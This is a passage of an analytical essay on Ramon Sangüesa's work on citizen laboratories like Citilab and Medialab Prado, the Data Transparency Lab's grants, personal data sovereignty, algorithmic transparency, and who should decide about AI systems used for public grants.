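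Amasté has the stronger argument about the name, and Sangüesa had partly conceded it by predicting what would happen to "kitchen". They differ much less about practice, because both wanted labs to depend less on institutions and more on the people around them. Neither returned to the question of who should control a lab's money.

### What later research has found

Nobody seems to have tested Sangüesa's criticism of Citilab since. Araújo, Penteado and Santos (2021), in *Political Participation and Citizen Innovation Laboratories*, studied Citilab and Medialab Prado and judged them far more favourably, as transformative experiences that promote a politics of the commons. Psegiannaki and García-Triviño cite that study when they say that Citilab's governing body includes social, political, academic and business institutions, which they treat as a sign of openness. They then repeat Sangüesa's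 statement that management alone chooses the projects, putting it in the present tense without newer evidence. The two descriptions are compatible, because a board can include many kinds of institutions without including anyone whom residents have chosen.

*Radical innovation for the post-COVID city*, Cuesta Fernández's bachelor's thesis on five Spanish laboratories, is the most detailed recent account of Citilab. He interviewed one representative of each laboratory between December 2024 and February 2025, including Laia Sánchez, now Citilab's coordinator of citizen labs. Citilab had a budget of 1.3 million euros in 2024. It runs a free-access digital space and a coworking area, teaches children programming and robotics, and still has its Seniorlab. It says it wants citizens to help design policies and cultural programmes.

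Cuesta Fernández describes no procedure by which residents choose Citilab's projects or its managers. He reports that the council's support brought constraints as well as stability, and that priorities shifted when the political leadership or the department responsible changed. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the arrangement Sangüesa criticised continued. His thesis is about how laboratories affect their cities, and he spoke to the people who run them, not to their members.

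Evidence on Spanish laboratories in general is also patchy. *Los laboratorios ciudadanos en el ámbito educativo* (Travieso-Rodríguez, Hernández-Martín and colleagues, 2026) used a July 2024 search of the European network's database to identify 17 Spanish labs with some connection to education, including Citilab. Most had mixed funding, with public bodies slightly ahead of companies. The study describes the labs but doesn't measure their results, and it calls for more reliable and up-to-date data. It also warns of a "technocratic" kind of laboratory, where participants supply data or test prototypes but can't define the problem. Sangüesa had made a very similar criticism of living labs more than a decade earlier.

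The thesis found that the five laboratories had influenced some public policies, but their effect remained mostly within their own circle and changes of local government could undo it. Valencia's Ciuta·lab, founded in 2021, almost completely stopped working in mid-2023 after the city's government changed. Medialab Prado's relationship with Madrid's council became more distant after the 2019 elections. Cooperative City's *Medialab Prado* reports that in 2021 the council did not renew the director's contract and announced that it would move the centre, which led to protests. Psegiannaki and García-Triviño say that it has since lost its character as a citizen laboratory.

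Sangüesa's comparison missed a weakness in Medialab Prado, his preferred example. Its participants could propose and join projects, but they could not stop the council from changing the institution. Citilab, whose management he had found so closed, has outlasted Medialab Prado as a citizen laboratory. The local elections explain much of what happened in Madrid and Valencia, so these few cases don't show that openness makes a laboratory fragile.

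## Data transparency and AI in Sangüesa's later work

In October 2015, Sangüesa was coordinating the Data Transparency Lab, which paid researchers to build software that shows people what companies do with their personal data. According to CCCB, it was a joint initiative of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Mozilla Foundation, the Open Data Institute and the research arm of Telefónica, the Spanish telephone company. It worked mainly through grants and a yearly conference, so it was a lab in a looser sense than Citilab.

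The Data Transparency Lab began with a meeting in Barcelona in November 2014. In *The kickoff of the Data Transparency Lab*, Alonso reports that the speakers were worried that a traveller could see different prices for the same trip on a Mac and a PC, and that as many as 300 companies could watch someone read a newspaper online. They also feared that users would lose trust in the web altogether. Alonso gives the main goal as finding a way for people to control the data they generate, though the speakers also wanted that data to stay valuable to advertisers and online shops. But a company that shows its customers everything it collects may win their trust without giving them any way to change what it does.

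### The price of a Facebook session

In 2015 the lab gave its first six grants, of 50,000 euros each, to university teams. A team at the Carlos III University of Madrid used one to build the Facebook Data Valuation Tool, a browser plug-in that estimates how much money Facebook makes from the person who installs it.

The plug-in takes the user's country, gender, age and relationship status, and looks up what advertisers have recently paid to reach people like that, according to *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018). Advertisers pay one price per thousand ads shown and another per click, so the estimate for a session is:

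(ads shown ÷ 1,000) × price per thousand + clicks × price per click

If Facebook charged 4 euros per thousand ads shown and 50 cents per click, someone who saw 50 ads and clicked on one would earn the company about 70 cents.

By 2018, more than 7,000 people had installed the plug-in and agreed to let the researchers use their anonymised data. They were a little like the masked woman in *Kitchen Stories*, who was measured for somebody else's study, but they had volunteered and got something back.

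The plug-in made people more aware of what their data is worth, according to *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (2022), a study of reactions to Facebook's data collection. Evidence on whether awareness leads to action is mixed. The same study cites a field experiment with 425 people, in which more detailed information about web tracking made them more inclined to protect their privacy. It also cites research finding that most users would not have used a privacy dashboard and that it would not have changed their behaviour.

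Another early grant went to Northeastern University in Boston, whose ReCon tool shows people what their phone apps send to other companies. The team also planned to let users control what the apps shared, a power the Facebook plug-in doesn't offer. But someone who stops a taxi app from passing on her location still has no say in the app's design, including how it sets fares or assigns drivers.

### Who chose the projects

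The people whose data these tools concerned also had no say in which tools the lab funded. Think Big's *300,000 euro funding, 6 projects* (2015) reports that in the first round, a committee of data and privacy experts reviewed more than 60 applications and drew up a shortlist. A board with one member from each of the four founding organisations then made the final choice.

By 2017 the review committee had 25 members, including staff of the US Federal Trade Commission and the French data protection authority, but nobody from a consumer or citizens' group. Telefónica's *Data Transparency Lab Grants Program Call for Proposals 2017* (2017), which lists the members, also asked applicants to explain who would benefit from their tool and how they planned to recruit users. The users would therefore join after the researchers had decided what to build.

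Sangüesa's criticism of Citilab also applies to the Data Transparency Lab, except that the lab published its call, its criteria and the names of its reviewers. How much influence he had over these rules is unclear. Expert review is a sensible way to judge whether a tool will work, but it is less obviously suited to deciding which uses of data people most need to see. All six of the first projects covered websites, online services or phone apps, and none covered what a telephone company knows about its own customers.

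The 2017 call added algorithmic bias as a priority and listed explainable AI among its topics. One of that year's grants went to FA\*IR, open-source software meant to make rankings fairer to different groups, for example when recruiters search for people online (Telefónica (2017)). Someone has to decide which groups count and how evenly they should appear, and a job-seeker could reasonably want a say in both. The programme had the same gap as the living labs between helping users and letting them decide, though one grant programme is not enough to judge how AI projects in general treat the people they affect.

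### Sovereignty over personal data

Sangüesa also founded MyData Hub Barcelona. According to his biography in *AI as a Design Material*, a 2019 article by Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig, the hub is part of an international network that promotes sovereignty over personal data. datos.gob.es (2023), the Spanish government's open-data site, describes the network's organisation, MyData Global, as a non-profit that argues for human-centred management of such data. At present, large platforms have the resources to collect data, trade it and use it to make decisions, while individuals must work hard to gain a little control. Under the network's approach, a patient might move her records from one health app to another and stop the first from using them.

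This goes further than transparency, because she can act on what she learns. But an individual right does little about a system that judges people by patterns in other people's data. A bank can refuse a loan to someone who has told it only what is on the application form, because its model has learned from thousands of earlier borrowers. If she withdrew her data afterwards, the model would barely change.

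### Why seeing the code is not enough

In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic transparency* (2018), Sangüesa treats the demand for transparency as an attempt to restore agency to people subject to other people's algorithms. In one of his examples, an applicant who is refused a grant or loan should know both which data the system used and how it reached that decision.

Campaigners usually ask for the code as well. Sangüesa thinks access to it is essential but may not be enough to understand a system. He says even experts may find the code unintelligible, partly because programmers leave in old sections whose purpose nobody recorded. The programmers of a neural network, which learns numerical patterns from examples, may be unable to work out why it behaved as it did. Even if they can, they still have to explain it to people without their training.

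A clear explanation of how the system reached its decision doesn't justify the decision. A bank might justify refusing a loan by saying it would have increased the bank's risk, and a grant-giver might say it was favouring minorities who had always been left out. An applicant can dispute these ethical and legal reasons without knowing any programming, which is hard to reconcile with Sangüesa's competence condition of 2013.

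Sangüesa names the Data Transparency Lab among the initiatives that try to build fairness and transparency into algorithms. He writes that many such initiatives fail because part of the solution lies in the social and political practices around the technology. Following the sociologist Ulrich Beck, he also calls AI a "risk technology" because it affects whole societies but exposes some groups to more risk than others. He says the most vulnerable groups have so far suffered most from its decisions. He wants a public debate that includes everyone affected, though officials can ignore what they hear in such a debate.

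Cerrillo and Velasco (2025) write that Spanish public bodies frequently give no timely or up-to-date information about the AI systems they use, sometimes because they don't have it and sometimes because they fear that people would use it to get round the systems.

### AI as a material that changes

The 2019 article introduces a special issue of a design journal. Sangüesa wrote it with Ariel Guersenzvaig, a design theorist at Elisava, a Barcelona design school where Sangüesa had directed technology research. They contrast AI with plywood and aluminium, whose behaviour a designer can predict from the laws of physics. A system that learns may behave differently when it receives new data, and they knew of no straightforward way to look inside a model and make it fully predictable. For example, a recommendation service may suit its first users, but its recommendations may change as it is retrained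 on their clicks. In many current products the model changes only when its supplier replaces it, but a designer who has built on it faces much the same problem.

In 2013 Sangüesa used "agency" mostly for something citizens lacked, although he already wrote that it did not belong only to the human part of a system. In 2019 the word mostly describes machines. Some artificial agents pursue goals set by the person they act for, like a program that books the cheapest train for its owner. Others pursue their own goals and start acting when conditions around them require it. A program that reroutes power when it detects a fault in the grid comes close, although an engineer still chose its goal.

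User-centred design, which starts from the needs of a human user, works badly for such systems because the user may be another program, and because people and systems keep adapting to each other after launch. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig mention methods that treat people and artificial agents as performing a task together, or that look at a service from the agent's point of view. For citizens, it matters more that the user of a benefits system is the official at the screen, while the person whose benefit depends on it may never touch it. Designers can meet the official's needs very well and still produce a system that works badly for the claimant.

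The authors also describe a gap between how data scientists and designers judge a system. Data scientists use measures such as how often a model is right, which don't translate directly into the qualities designers care about, such as the user's experience. The authors saw multidisciplinary teams as the only way forward for the time being.

Users also want to know why a system did what it did. Some methods try to show how it works, while others have it explain its decisions, and the authors note that the answers are hard to put simply. They think users have less confidence in a system they don't understand. Páez (2025) is more cautious in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, pointing out that there is no standard definition of a transparent algorithm and that the claim that transparency builds trust is more an assumption than a finding. In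 any case, people should trust a biased system less once they can see how it works.

The article's main concerns include bias, because a model can pass on and amplify the discrimination in its data, and harm to the environment. The authors report that training a large model could emit almost five times as much carbon as an average American car, fuel included. That comparison comes from a 2019 magazine article and can't be used to judge today's models. Both problems can harm people who never use the system, and a team of designers and data scientists could easily overlook them.

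Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig wrote for designers and gave no procedure for citizens to decide whether to build an AI system or what its aims should be. Their work connects to Sangüesa's case for participation through his 2013 article, where he understood digitisation as the automation of decisions as well as the conversion of information into code. If that is right, democratic control of technology has to include control of those decisions. This connection is an inference from texts six years apart. Sangüesa seems to have published no position on AI governance between 2020 and 2026.

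### Who would decide about a grant

In a hypothetical example, a town council can afford 100 grants for home repairs and receives 500 applications. It buys a system that learns from officials' past decisions and scores each application.

Somebody has to set the system's goal. It could favour the owners whose homes are in the worst condition or those most likely to finish the work on time, and these will often be different people. If the council leaves this to the supplier, it treats a political choice as a technical setting. Somebody also has to choose the data, and records of past decisions omit residents who never applied because they found the form too difficult.

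Suppose that in a test the system agrees with experienced officials on 460 of the 500 applications, or 92%. A data scientist might be satisfied with that rate even if 30 of the 40 disagreements concern the 60 applicants who filled in the form in a second language. The system would then disagree with the officials on half of that group and on only about 2% of everyone else. After the launch, nobody may notice, because the council will inspect the homes it paid to repair, not the ones it turned down. If the contract runs for four years and cannot be ended early, even a councillor who sees the errors may be unable to stop the system.

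Spain had a related dispute in the BOSCO case, over access to the source code of a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Quintana discusses intellectual property and public security as limits on such access. Publishing the code helps experts find mistakes in how a program applies a rule, but it doesn't let applicants choose a different rule.

Publishing the code of the grant system would count as informing, the third rung of Arnstein's ladder. Asking residents to comment on the scoring would be consultation, the fourth, if the council remains free to ignore them. Co-design, in which residents help set the goal and choose the data, could fall on either of the next two rungs. It is placation, the fifth, if the council can overrule the residents, and partnership, the sixth, if it has to reach an agreement with them. A binding vote on whether to use the system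 would be delegated power, the seventh. Citizen control, the eighth, would require residents to also run the programme and decide what to put to the vote.

Most voters will never apply for a repair grant, so a majority could vote for a system that fails half of the 60 applicants. Those applicants might be better protected if they chose people who could see the error figures and suspend the system.

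Ferrer-Sapena and Sánchez-Arnau (2025) observe in *La transparencia de las administraciones públicas en la era de la inteligencia* that understanding public algorithms often takes technical knowledge most people lack. That is a good reason not to rely on residents to audit the software, but residents can still decide which homes should come first.
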